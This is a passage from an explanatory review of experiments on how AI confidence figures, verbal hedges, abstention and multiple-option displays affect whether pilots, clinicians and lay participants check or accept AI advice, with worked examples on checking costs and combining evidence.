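A real system can't hedge only on its wrong moves, because it doesn't know which ones they are. It has to rely on its own uncertainty, which was a poor guide in this experiment. Of the moves flagged as uncertain, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. For some right moves, people accepted 87% without a hedge and 49% with one. Overall, the differences between people who saw these uncertainty-based hedges and people who saw descriptions alone were not statistically significant, so the experiment shows no benefit and does not firmly establish harm.

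The plain description of the piece helped without expressing any doubt. Participants could check it against the instruction the AI had received. In terms of the checking rule, it made checking easier and more likely to catch an error. However, the participants were judging recordings, and their choices had no consequences. Answers counted as non-acceptance even when the participant wanted to ask the AI for an explanation, which is a sensible response to a hedge.

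### Hedging in words

Chatbots usually express doubt in phrases instead of numbers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such phrases on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no questions about medical facts. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions, and everyone could use the internet. One group saw only plain answers. In another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but".

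First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect. People without the AI were right 74% of the time, so the hedges did little more than undo the harm of consulting a system that was wrong on half of the questions.

The accuracy gain is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that the group with first-person hedges caught more wrong answers than the group without hedges and was no worse at accepting right ones. Within that group, though, hedging a particular answer mostly changed how willing people were to accept it. Their estimates imply a *d′* of about 1.3 both with and without a hedge, while the criterion fell from about 0.8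 to 0.6.

The hedges probably reminded people to verify. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported using their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. Some wrote that they had followed the links or searched because the AI was unsure. When an AI is unreliable and people can search the internet, almost any reminder to check will help. The people who watched recordings of the puzzle game had nothing to look up, so a badly placed hedge could only make them suspicious.

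People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to choose the milder wording, even though the stronger wording improved accuracy more.

### Withholding advice

A system can also withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low, which researchers call abstention. The designer then decides how much confidence is enough, a judgment the reviewer would otherwise make from a displayed figure. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how abstention changes people's response to the advice the system still gives.

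The analysis covered 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. In each decision, two options were good by established financial principles and the rest were clearly worse, so these were factual questions with two right answers. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and then saw "No advice available" on two of the early decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

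The effect of abstention depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance on the last two decisions was 38% with constant advice and 53% with occasional abstention. Among the others, it was 73% with constant advice and 68% with abstention, a difference that was not significant by itself. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this pattern to the mental fatigue confident people feel when they keep weighing advice against their own opinion.

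Another possible reason is that where one group received no recommendation, the other received a recommendation for a particular good option, even if the participant had already picked the other good one. Confident participants may have grown tired of these pointless corrections. If so, the comparison overstates the benefit of giving no recommendation.

Higher acceptance did no damage in the experiment because none of the advice was wrong. With a fallible system, the same confident reviewers might also rubber-stamp more errors, especially if they assume that the AI has already filtered out its doubtful recommendations. In the experiment, the AI abstained at random, and participants could not have known this.

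### What the reviewer can add

A confidence figure can't solve one problem with the checking rule, which is that cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. The chance of catching an error, *d*, therefore tends to fall along with *p*, and checking can be less useful when the AI is less certain. With the costs used earlier, checking a match at 80% confidence prevents an expected loss of 10 if the officer catches half of the errors. At 60% confidence, if the image is so poor that the officer catches only one error in ten, checking prevents an expected loss of 4, which only equals the cost of the check.

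In an early study (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that participants followed the AI more often when it displayed high confidence, as intended, but the joint accuracy of human and AI didn't improve. According to Poelitz and colleagues, participants also struggled with cases in which the AI had low confidence.

Later experiments with better figures produced modest gains. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, asked 445 people to predict facts about strangers, such as whether a student had passed a course. Seeing the AI's prediction made people much more accurate. Adding a well-calibrated uncertainty figure improved accuracy slightly further, but the gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Seven of the 148 people who saw the figure were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who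 saw only predictions.

Marusich and colleagues attribute the rarity of such successes to the people and the AI having exactly the same information. The study's uncertainty estimates were also better than most users will see, because the researchers checked them against the right answers, which a working system doesn't have.

Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, also found that people shown probabilities did no better than the AI alone. They asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in photographs, with a ranked list of suggestions from an AI. Adding probabilities to the list raised accuracy from 52% to 57%, but always picking the AI's first suggestion would have given 59%. A higher score in such an experiment may mean that people copied the AI more closely, which would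 not help a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

Results differ when people know things the AI doesn't. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players, with questions written to expose the blind spots of both people and AI. Each team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then settled on a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, compared with 59% for a randomly chosen AI suggestion. Their final answers were right 82% of the time, slightly more often than if they had picked a correct AI suggestion whenever there was one.

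This success seldom came from the players' use of confidence scores. An observer watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised their answers. Decisions based on the players' own knowledge were right 92% of the time, compared with 52% for those based on confidence scores. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already said nitrogen and kept its answer.

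The comparison wasn't controlled. Only about 2% of the decisions rested on confidence scores, and players may have turned to the scores mainly when they knew nothing about the subject. The scores also came from systems built by different people, so 93% from one was not comparable with 87% from another. Still, the players in Gor and colleagues' study clearly improved on the AI advice, largely because they knew the subject. The study doesn't establish whether professional expertise has the same effect in a cockpit or a clinic.

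### Formats, and whether people slow down

Designers once hoped that the right way of displaying uncertainty would make people think harder. In 2023, Prabhudesai and colleagues showed people an AI's estimates of house prices with quantile dot plots, in which each dot represents an equally likely value. According to Kim and colleagues, the plots forced participants to slow down and think analytically.

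Later measurements don't show a general effect on how long people take. Marusich and colleagues found no significant difference in response times whether or not people saw uncertainty. Participants in the plant and animal experiment took about ten seconds per picture with or without probabilities. In the medical experiment, people spent 2.23 minutes on answers with an impersonal hedge and 1.84 minutes on plain ones. First-person hedges affected accuracy more than impersonal ones did, but had no significant effect on time.

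In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues compared a single probability with a range of probabilities, and a needle on a scale with a dot plot. They had predicted that the more detailed displays would work better, but found no significant difference in accuracy.

Simplifying a confidence figure can hide information a reviewer needs. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to choose replies to customers' emails. An AI ranked the possible replies and rated them with either decimal numbers or traffic lights. In one case the AI's first choice was wrong and scored 0.50, while the correct reply scored 0.24. The traffic lights showed these scores as yellow and red. Of the people who saw the lights, 84% chose correctly, compared with 96% of those who saw numbers.

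In another case the wrong reply scored 0.57 and the correct one 0.43, and both received a yellow light. This time the traffic lights did better than the numbers, with 88% correct against 66%. The equal lights left the choice to the reader, whereas the wrong reply still had the higher number. Markus and colleagues had only a few such cases, which differed in difficulty, and no group without an uncertainty display. The pattern suggests that the choice of cut-off points between colours matters, because they determine which cases look settled.

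The best format also depends on what people can check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with written explanations on two kinds of reasoning problem, using 20 people per condition and an AI that was right 60% of the time. On verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 47% when they also saw probabilities. Adding an explanation written by a language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, and raised the share of the AI's errors that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%.

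On visual pattern puzzles, explanations gave no such advantage. People who read them corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, although the differences among the formats were not significant. A reader can follow a verbal argument step by step and find the flaw, but an explanation of a visual pattern may be harder to compare with the picture, and so may only make the answer sound better. In a smaller study of the same puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that explanations raised people's confidence without changing their accuracy.

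The probabilities for the visual puzzles contained information that people failed to use. Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough above the next one, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have achieved 69.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for people shown the same probabilities. The researchers applied the rule after the fact, so it may do less well on new puzzles, but the result indicates that people had trouble using the probabilities to decide when to accept the AI's answer.

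### The model's ignorance or the world's randomness

A single percentage doesn't show why the AI is uncertain. Marusich and colleagues distinguish data uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and can't be reduced, from model uncertainty, which is about whether the system has learned the right model. A face match may be uncertain because the camera image is blurred or, even with a sharp image, because the software was trained on few faces of that kind.

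The distinction matters for the checking rule because it affects *d*. A second look at a blurred image will rarely reveal much. If the image is sharp but the software is poorly trained, an officer with a good eye for faces may well catch the error. Two matches could both show 70% even though only one is worth the officer's time. A label that gave the source of the doubt could, in principle, direct reviewers to the cases where checking helps.

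Evidence that people would use such a label is indirect. The closest comes from the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, which compared first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") with impersonal ones ("It's not clear"). Asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 21% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52%, compared with 41%). The wording therefore influenced what people thought caused the uncertainty, and first-person hedges had the stronger effect on accuracy.

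That doesn't show whether labels would improve discrimination. The hedges were assigned at random, so neither phrase described a real source of uncertainty, and a first-person statement may simply be more engaging. A proper test would label each case truthfully and measure whether reviewers checked more often where checking could help.

Uncertainty about value tradeoffs would remain even with a perfectly trained model and noiseless data, so it is neither model uncertainty nor data uncertainty. If a display presented it as ordinary low confidence, a reviewer of a frail patient's case would recheck the scans, when the open question is what the patient wants.

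## What pilots and clinicians do when shown an AI's confidence

Most participants in experiments on confidence figures were members of the public working on puzzles, quiz questions or pictures. Pilots and clinicians have years of training, and their mistakes can kill. Their training and the stakes could help them use a confidence figure well, or lead them to ignore it and trust their own judgment. The experiments with pilots and clinicians also concern factual questions, such as whether a scan shows cancer, and nearly all used simulations or archived cases, so wrong answers harmed nobody.

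### An icing aid with changing confidence

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail disturbs the airflow and can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a decision aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect icing and respond to it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw its continually updated confidence and how that confidence had changed over time.

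The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. Both groups had the same aid and some information about its reliability, so the benefit came from knowing when to trust it. An officer who sees a separate figure for each face match has the same advantage over one who knows only the average.

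Some of the benefit probably depended on feedback. A pilot whose first response is wrong can see within moments that the aircraft isn't recovering, and a drop in the aid's confidence then suggests why. But an officer who confirms a look-alike may not find out for months. Most reviewers are closer to the officer's position, so a confidence figure has to help them before they can see the consequences of their decisions.

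### Fewer checks on emergency diversions

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste et al., 2016), a NASA study, measured what pilots checked. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 flight hours, played ground operators who had to find landing sites for aircraft that couldn't reach their destinations. Each pilot worked under time pressure through six scenarios, each with six aircraft. A planning tool recommended an airport and runway for every aircraft.

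In a third of the scenarios, pilots saw only the recommendation and basic facts such as runway length. In another third, the tool added the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt, and in the rest it also gave its reasons. The recommended runway offered a chance of 80% or more for half of the aircraft (low risk), while the best available chance for the others was between 40% and 65% (high risk). Pilots could always open the weather broadcast and approach charts for the recommended airport, which counted as verification, or look into other airports.

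| Share of cases | Recommendation only | With a success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Verified the recommendation, low-risk flights | 62% | 28–34% |
| Verified the recommendation, high-risk flights | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports, low-risk flights | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other airports, high-risk flights | 73% | 76–78% |

The ranges in the last column cover the scenarios with and without reasons, which had nearly the same results. The overall drop in verification was statistically significant, as was the drop in looking at other airports for low-risk flights. Pilots said they trusted the tool more when it displayed more information.

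Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots seemed to accept the tool's estimate of a high risk, but not that its recommendation was the best option. One explanation is that pilots have more reason to spend time looking for an alternative when the recommended runway has a lower chance of success. If that chance is 95%, no other runway can improve on it by more than 5 percentage points, whereas at 55% a better runway could add as much as 45.

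However, the pilots did not use the time they saved on safe flights to make more checks on high-risk ones. On high-risk flights, they looked at other airports about as often as they did without the figure, and verified the recommendation less often. The measures recorded whether a pilot looked but not how thoroughly, so the pilots may have spent some of the saved time on longer checks.

The experiment can't show whether the lost checks would have mattered, because the tool always recommended the option that scored best in its own calculations. By that standard, a pilot who approved every diversion without reading it would have made no mistakes, so the experiment couldn't measure overreliance or pilots' ability to tell good advice from bad.

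The abstract also suggests that pilots accepted more recommendations when they saw more information, but that effect was not statistically significant. Acceptance was high throughout, and only risk made a significant difference. Pilots accepted 79% to 95% of the recommendations for low-risk flights and 73% to 86% of those for high-risk flights, although one passage of the paper states that acceptance was higher for high-risk flights.

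The displayed probability was the predicted chance of landing on the first attempt, not the tool's confidence in its choice of runway. A tool could predict a 55% chance and still be certain that every other runway is worse. The probability also didn't show how the tool weighed factors such as distance, crosswinds and the number of people living under the approach path. Two experts who tried the scenarios beforehand wanted to give some factors more weight than others, and pilots said that in an emergency they also consider whether an airport has facilities for their airline. The experiment didn't test whether displaying those tradeoffs would change anyone's decision.

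Many pilots complained that they had to open too many menus to evaluate a recommendation, and wanted the weather reports and charts to appear beside it. Under the checking rule, this would make checking easier and might restore some of the checks that people skip when they see a reassuring confidence figure.

Experienced operators may also know a tool's weak points without any display. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers work safely with tools that are not completely reliable, because they recognise when a tool is unreliable and know how to work around it. Nobody has that experience with a newly installed AI system, so accurate confidence figures could be most useful in its first months.

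### How radiologists respond to wrong suggestions

Clinicians' responses to AI suggestions without a confidence figure provide a baseline for judging what the figure adds. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from a supposed AI. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious an image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

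When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience put about 80% of the mammograms in the right category. When it was wrong, accuracy was 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among the very experienced.

These figures compare readings with correct AI suggestions to readings with incorrect ones. Without a comparison to unassisted readings, they don't show how many of the errors the AI caused. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have made the radiologists unusually trusting. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need confirmation and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

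Sánchez also describes a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cases per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. AI can thus improve overall results and still mislead readers when it is wrong.

Experience seemed to give complete protection in a smaller experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the blood vessels of the brain. Among cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked without the AI, but only 23% when they saw its alarms. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Seniority is still not a reliable safeguard, because each percentage rests on only 30 readings and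 the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were also affected.

### Percentages for radiographers and residents

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that displayed its confidence. The 94 participants were qualified radiographers, who take X-rays, and radiography students. Each examined a few sets of X-rays of the arm or hand and decided whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis, with its confidence as a percentage. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study.

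Participants' accuracy rose from 49% before any feedback to 63% at the end when the AI was right, but fell from 62% to 57.5% when it was wrong. On the examinations the AI got wrong, students' accuracy fell by about ten percentage points and qualified radiographers' by about four. The heatmap alone helped little and made participants worse at recognising X-rays with an abnormality.

The harm from wrong advice was small compared with the gap that Dratsch and colleagues found. It may have helped that Rainey and colleagues' participants had already given their own answer, although the heart-sound trial suggests that answering first doesn't always protect people from wrong advice. Participants' average trust in the AI also fell from about 4 out of 5 to a little over 3, even though nobody told them which answers were right.

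The percentage always appeared with the diagnosis, so its separate effect is unknown. The percentage would have been a poor guide in the four examinations that the paper illustrates. The AI was right in two of them, with 84% and 97% confidence, and wrong in the other two, with 65% and 99.3%. A radiographer who trusted the 99.3% figure would have missed an abnormality.

Medical systems often display the risk of a disease instead of the AI's confidence in its answer, and the two are easy to confuse. If a calibrated AI puts the risk of cancer at *r*, its confidence in the likelier answer is

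$$\max(r,\ 1 - r)$$

A 3% risk of cancer is equivalent to 97% confidence that there is no cancer. A 50% risk is the most uncertain prediction possible, although it may look more alarming than uncertain.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested how such figures affect residents, doctors training as radiologists. Twenty residents read 15 written reports of invented breast-imaging cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated the cases, and two radiologists reviewed them. Each report came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a short interpretation. Some estimates fitted the case, while others were off by 33 to 80 percentage points.

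Early-stage residents recommended the right next step 77% of the time when the estimate fitted the case and 45% when it was misleading. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents were right 91% of the time with fitting estimates and 89% with misleading ones. They also recognised the misleading estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 5 for fitting ones. Early-stage residents' median ratings were 3 and 4.

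The advanced residents' success may not carry over to real scans. The misleading estimates were far off, and the same report described the findings that contradicted them. With a real mammogram, a reader has to spot such findings in the image. Every case included an estimate, so the experiment doesn't show how well early-stage residents would have done without one.

A display can also make clinicians more confident without changing their decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents read mammograms, then reassessed them four weeks later with an AI that reported no, low, medium or high suspicion. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. In another 14.6% they changed only their confidence, and across all readings confidence rose more often than it fell.

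The residents' judgments moved somewhat closer to those of two experts. Before seeing the AI's output, the residents identified 72% of the breasts that the experts had placed in the top two categories of suspicion. After seeing it, they identified 82%. Nobody did a second reading without AI, so some of that gain may come from looking twice.

### A frequency format for skin cancer

In the experiments with radiographers and residents, no group saw the AI's advice without a percentage or suspicion level. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared several ways of displaying confidence with a version that displayed none. Their 50 participants had no training in diagnosing skin cancer, so the results apply more to patients using an app than to doctors. Each person judged 15 photographs as cancer or benign, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The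 AI was right on 12 of the 15.

One group saw no confidence figure, a second saw the AI's raw percentage, a third saw a calibrated percentage, and a fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency. For 72% confidence, the fourth group read that the AI would call 72 out of 100 similar samples benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

People who saw the AI's confidence as frequencies were more likely to switch to its answer when that confidence was higher. The groups that saw percentages, whether raw or calibrated, showed no detectable relationship between confidence and switching, so calibrating the figure was not enough to make people respond to it.

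Cao and colleagues chose frequencies because people often find them easier to understand, but their version may also have exaggerated the differences between cases. It squares the confidence to get the second number, so 72% becomes 51 correct cases in 100 and 95% becomes 90. Someone who looked mainly at that number would have seen a gap of 39 percentage points instead of 23.

Paying closer attention to confidence did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong one 44% of the time without a confidence figure, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with frequencies. With only about 20 such decisions in each group, the differences were far from statistically significant.

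The AI's three mistakes help explain this. Its raw confidence in them was 94%, 82% and 64%. Most participants had judged the first two cases correctly on their own, but nearly everyone had got the third wrong, so the two confident mistakes accounted for 80 of the 86 times a participant could have switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. In the 94% case, the AI classified a cancer as benign after 86% of participants had recognised it. Someone who had learned to follow high confidence would have been more likely to give up the right answer there.

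### Where readers look

An AI's scores can change where radiologists look within an image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. The AI scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With its help, the radiologists looked at the region containing a lesion for 5.4 seconds, up from 4.4, and looked at less of the rest of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%). Total reading time hardly changed.

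The radiologists became better at telling cancers from healthy breasts. The chance that they would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Concentrating on the regions the AI marks works well as long as it marks the right ones.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI marked only regions that scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed.

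The typical reader caught 71% of those 14 cancers without AI and 39% with it. Readers had evidently taken an empty screen to mean that there was no cancer, although it only meant that no region had reached the cut-off. They also looked slightly less actively at these images with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Some may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

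Even on 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared the case more often with AI (39% of the time) than without it (21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), a radiology news report on the study, describes a healthy breast examination with AI marks scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, although this was also their second look at the case.

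AuntMinnie also reports that the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, so a system that marked every faint suspicion would slow readers down. Showing fewer marks would leave more cancers on images with no marks. Neither eye-tracking study had a group that saw marks without scores, so it is unclear how much the scores themselves contributed.

### When the AI withholds its score

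An AI can also withhold some of its scores and display the rest. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians treating simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each condition has its own treatment. The AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100.

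Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every score, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of potentially harmful scores. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, and withheld all of the wrong ones and a few right ones. A system in clinical use could not identify its errors so well. The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's score was potentially harmful.

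| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The potentially harmful scores | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they had no AI. For patients with respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may well be worse than giving an unneeded one.

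Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, or concentrated on the conditions that did have scores. Yet every clinician in that group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

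Omitting a diagnosis is therefore different from showing it as uncertain. A score of 50 for heart failure, labelled as uncertain, would at least have kept the diagnosis on the screen. The experiment did not include such a display, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the missed treatments.

### Combining the AI's probability with one's own reading

Clinicians don't always defer to AI. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists saw an AI's probabilities for various diagnoses. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the radiologists knew the probabilities were well calibrated, but many overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. The combination of radiologist and AI did so badly that Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

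*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs on AI advice, describes the explanation that Agarwal and colleagues gave. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. A calculation with invented numbers shows why both mistakes matter. If the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction were independent pieces of evidence, the radiologist should combine them as

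$$\text{final odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L_{\text{own}} \times L_{\text{AI}}$$

where each *L* says how many times likelier that evidence is if the patient has the disease than if not.

Suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that would raise the probability to 50%, or even odds, so the radiologist's *L* is 9. The AI also arrives at 50%, so its *L* is 9 too. Multiplying the original odds by both values of *L* gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of pneumonia. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, it has added no new information, and the probability is still 50%. A radiologist who ignores this overlap will become far too confident whenever the AI agrees.

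Giving the AI too little weight does the most damage when it disagrees with the radiologist. Suppose the radiologist sees a clear X-ray, with an *L* of 1/9, while the AI has found independent evidence with an *L* of 81 and puts the risk at 90%. The correct combined probability is 50%, which calls for another look. If the radiologist treats the AI's evidence as though its *L* were only 9, the result is 10%, and the patient may go home.

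People in the skin-cancer experiment responded similarly when the AI agreed with them. Their confidence rose by an average of 14 points out of 100, and they changed their answer in only 6 of 375 cases. An AI that makes the same mistakes as its reviewer therefore makes the reviewer more confident when they are wrong and most need a second opinion.

Some specialists hardly use AI advice. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* switched to the AI's answer in only 10% of cases where they were wrong and it was right. They kept their own answer in 86% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. Because they rejected right advice about as often as wrong advice, the 86% mostly reflects a reluctance to change their minds rather than good judgment.

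*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* suggests that probabilities take effort to process, and that busy users may fall back on rules of thumb or ignore the numbers. This would explain both extremes, since a clinician who doesn't work through what 90% means can treat it as certainty or overrule it as just another opinion.

### Errors that come with high confidence

When pilots and clinicians do respond to an AI's confidence, they tend to pay more attention to cases where it is low and less to cases where it is high. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many errors the AI makes with high confidence. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, displaying 98% confidence on 900 of them and 70% on the other 100. If these figures are accurate, 18 of the high-confidence recommendations and 30 of the low-confidence ones are wrong.

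Without the confidence figures, a reviewer who checks 300 cases at random and spots half of the errors in them will catch about 7. With the figures, the reviewer can check only the 100 doubtful cases and catch 15, twice as many for a third of the work. But if the cases marked 98% are right only 90% of the time, they contain 90 errors. Checking 300 cases at random would then catch 18 errors, while the reviewer who follows the display would still catch 15 and miss all 90 errors in the cases marked 98%.

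The NASA experiment measured how much participants withdrew their attention, but it gave them no wrong advice. The medical experiments included many AI errors, such as a cancer called benign with 94% confidence and an abnormality missed with 99.3% confidence. But few of these experiments had a comparison group that didn't see the confidence figure, so they show the danger of confident errors more clearly than the effect of displaying confidence.

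Other signs of authority, such as citations, can have the same effect as a high percentage. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with help from a language model, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 77% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. But physicians who had been right resisted the model's wrong answers only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one. The questions with and without citations may have differed in difficulty, but such a large gap suggests that citations mostly made physicians more willing to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

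Explaining the source of the uncertainty may help with cases the AI marks as uncertain, but confident errors are harder to address. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a small test in which five medical experts judged an AI's classifications of blood cells, including some that were wrong despite a low uncertainty score. It concludes that uncertainty estimates alone are not enough to counter overconfidence in a model's predictions. A hospital or airline that displays confidence therefore needs to check some high-confidence cases at random, because the display gives reviewers no reason to open them.

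## Showing several options instead of one recommendation

When an AI is wrong but displays 98% confidence, the reviewer has no obvious reason to look further. Showing several options might give the reviewer a reason, since a doctor who sees three treatments has to choose between them. But reviewers might simply take whichever option comes first or looks best, which would still be rubber-stamping.

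The two expectations differ when the AI's top option is wrong. If alternatives make reviewers more vigilant, reviewers should reject that option more often than when they see it alone, without also rejecting correct options more often. If reviewers just take the first option, the alternatives should make little difference. Nearly all the relevant experiments used factual questions.

### Four ways to offer a choice

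Suppose the system for the frail patient has dropped the older drug and kept the other three treatments, which form the Pareto set. It could present the choice in four ways.

| Design | What the doctor sees | Work left to the doctor | How a default can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | The three treatments in order of score | Judging whether the order is right and whether anything is missing | The top position looks like a recommendation |
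| Unranked set | The same treatments in no particular order | Choosing among them | One treatment still has to appear first, and a set may contain only one |
| Display of acceptable actions | Limits, such as the highest dose the patient could tolerate | Devising a plan within the limits | Colours or the opening view favour some plans |
| Second opinion | Full chemotherapy from one system, comfort-focused care from another | Deciding whom to believe when they differ | Agreement looks like proof |

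Ranking the treatments also requires deciding how much weight to give each value, a decision that showing several options was supposed to leave open.

### Suggested routes and safe areas

In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder compared two displays for a system that detects ice on aircraft. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had a status display, which described the icing problem; nine had a command display, which gave instructions for handling it; and nine had neither. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than the unaided group when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information hurt performance most when it came as a command or when the pilots were unfamiliar with the kind of icing.

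One likely reason is that a pilot given a description, unlike one given a command, still has to work out a response, and may notice while doing so that the description doesn't fit the aircraft's behaviour. But the status display also gave a single answer to a factual question, and pilots who believed a wrong answer did worse than pilots with no aid.

A display of acceptable actions leaves more of the decision to the pilot than a single recommendation does. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, tested such a display with eight helicopter pilots, who flew simulated routes around bad weather using three displays. The plain display was a map of the targets and the weather. The advisory display added one suggested route with at most one turn. The constraint display instead shaded every point where a single turn would give a safe route, and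 drew ellipses to show how much distance each turning point would add.

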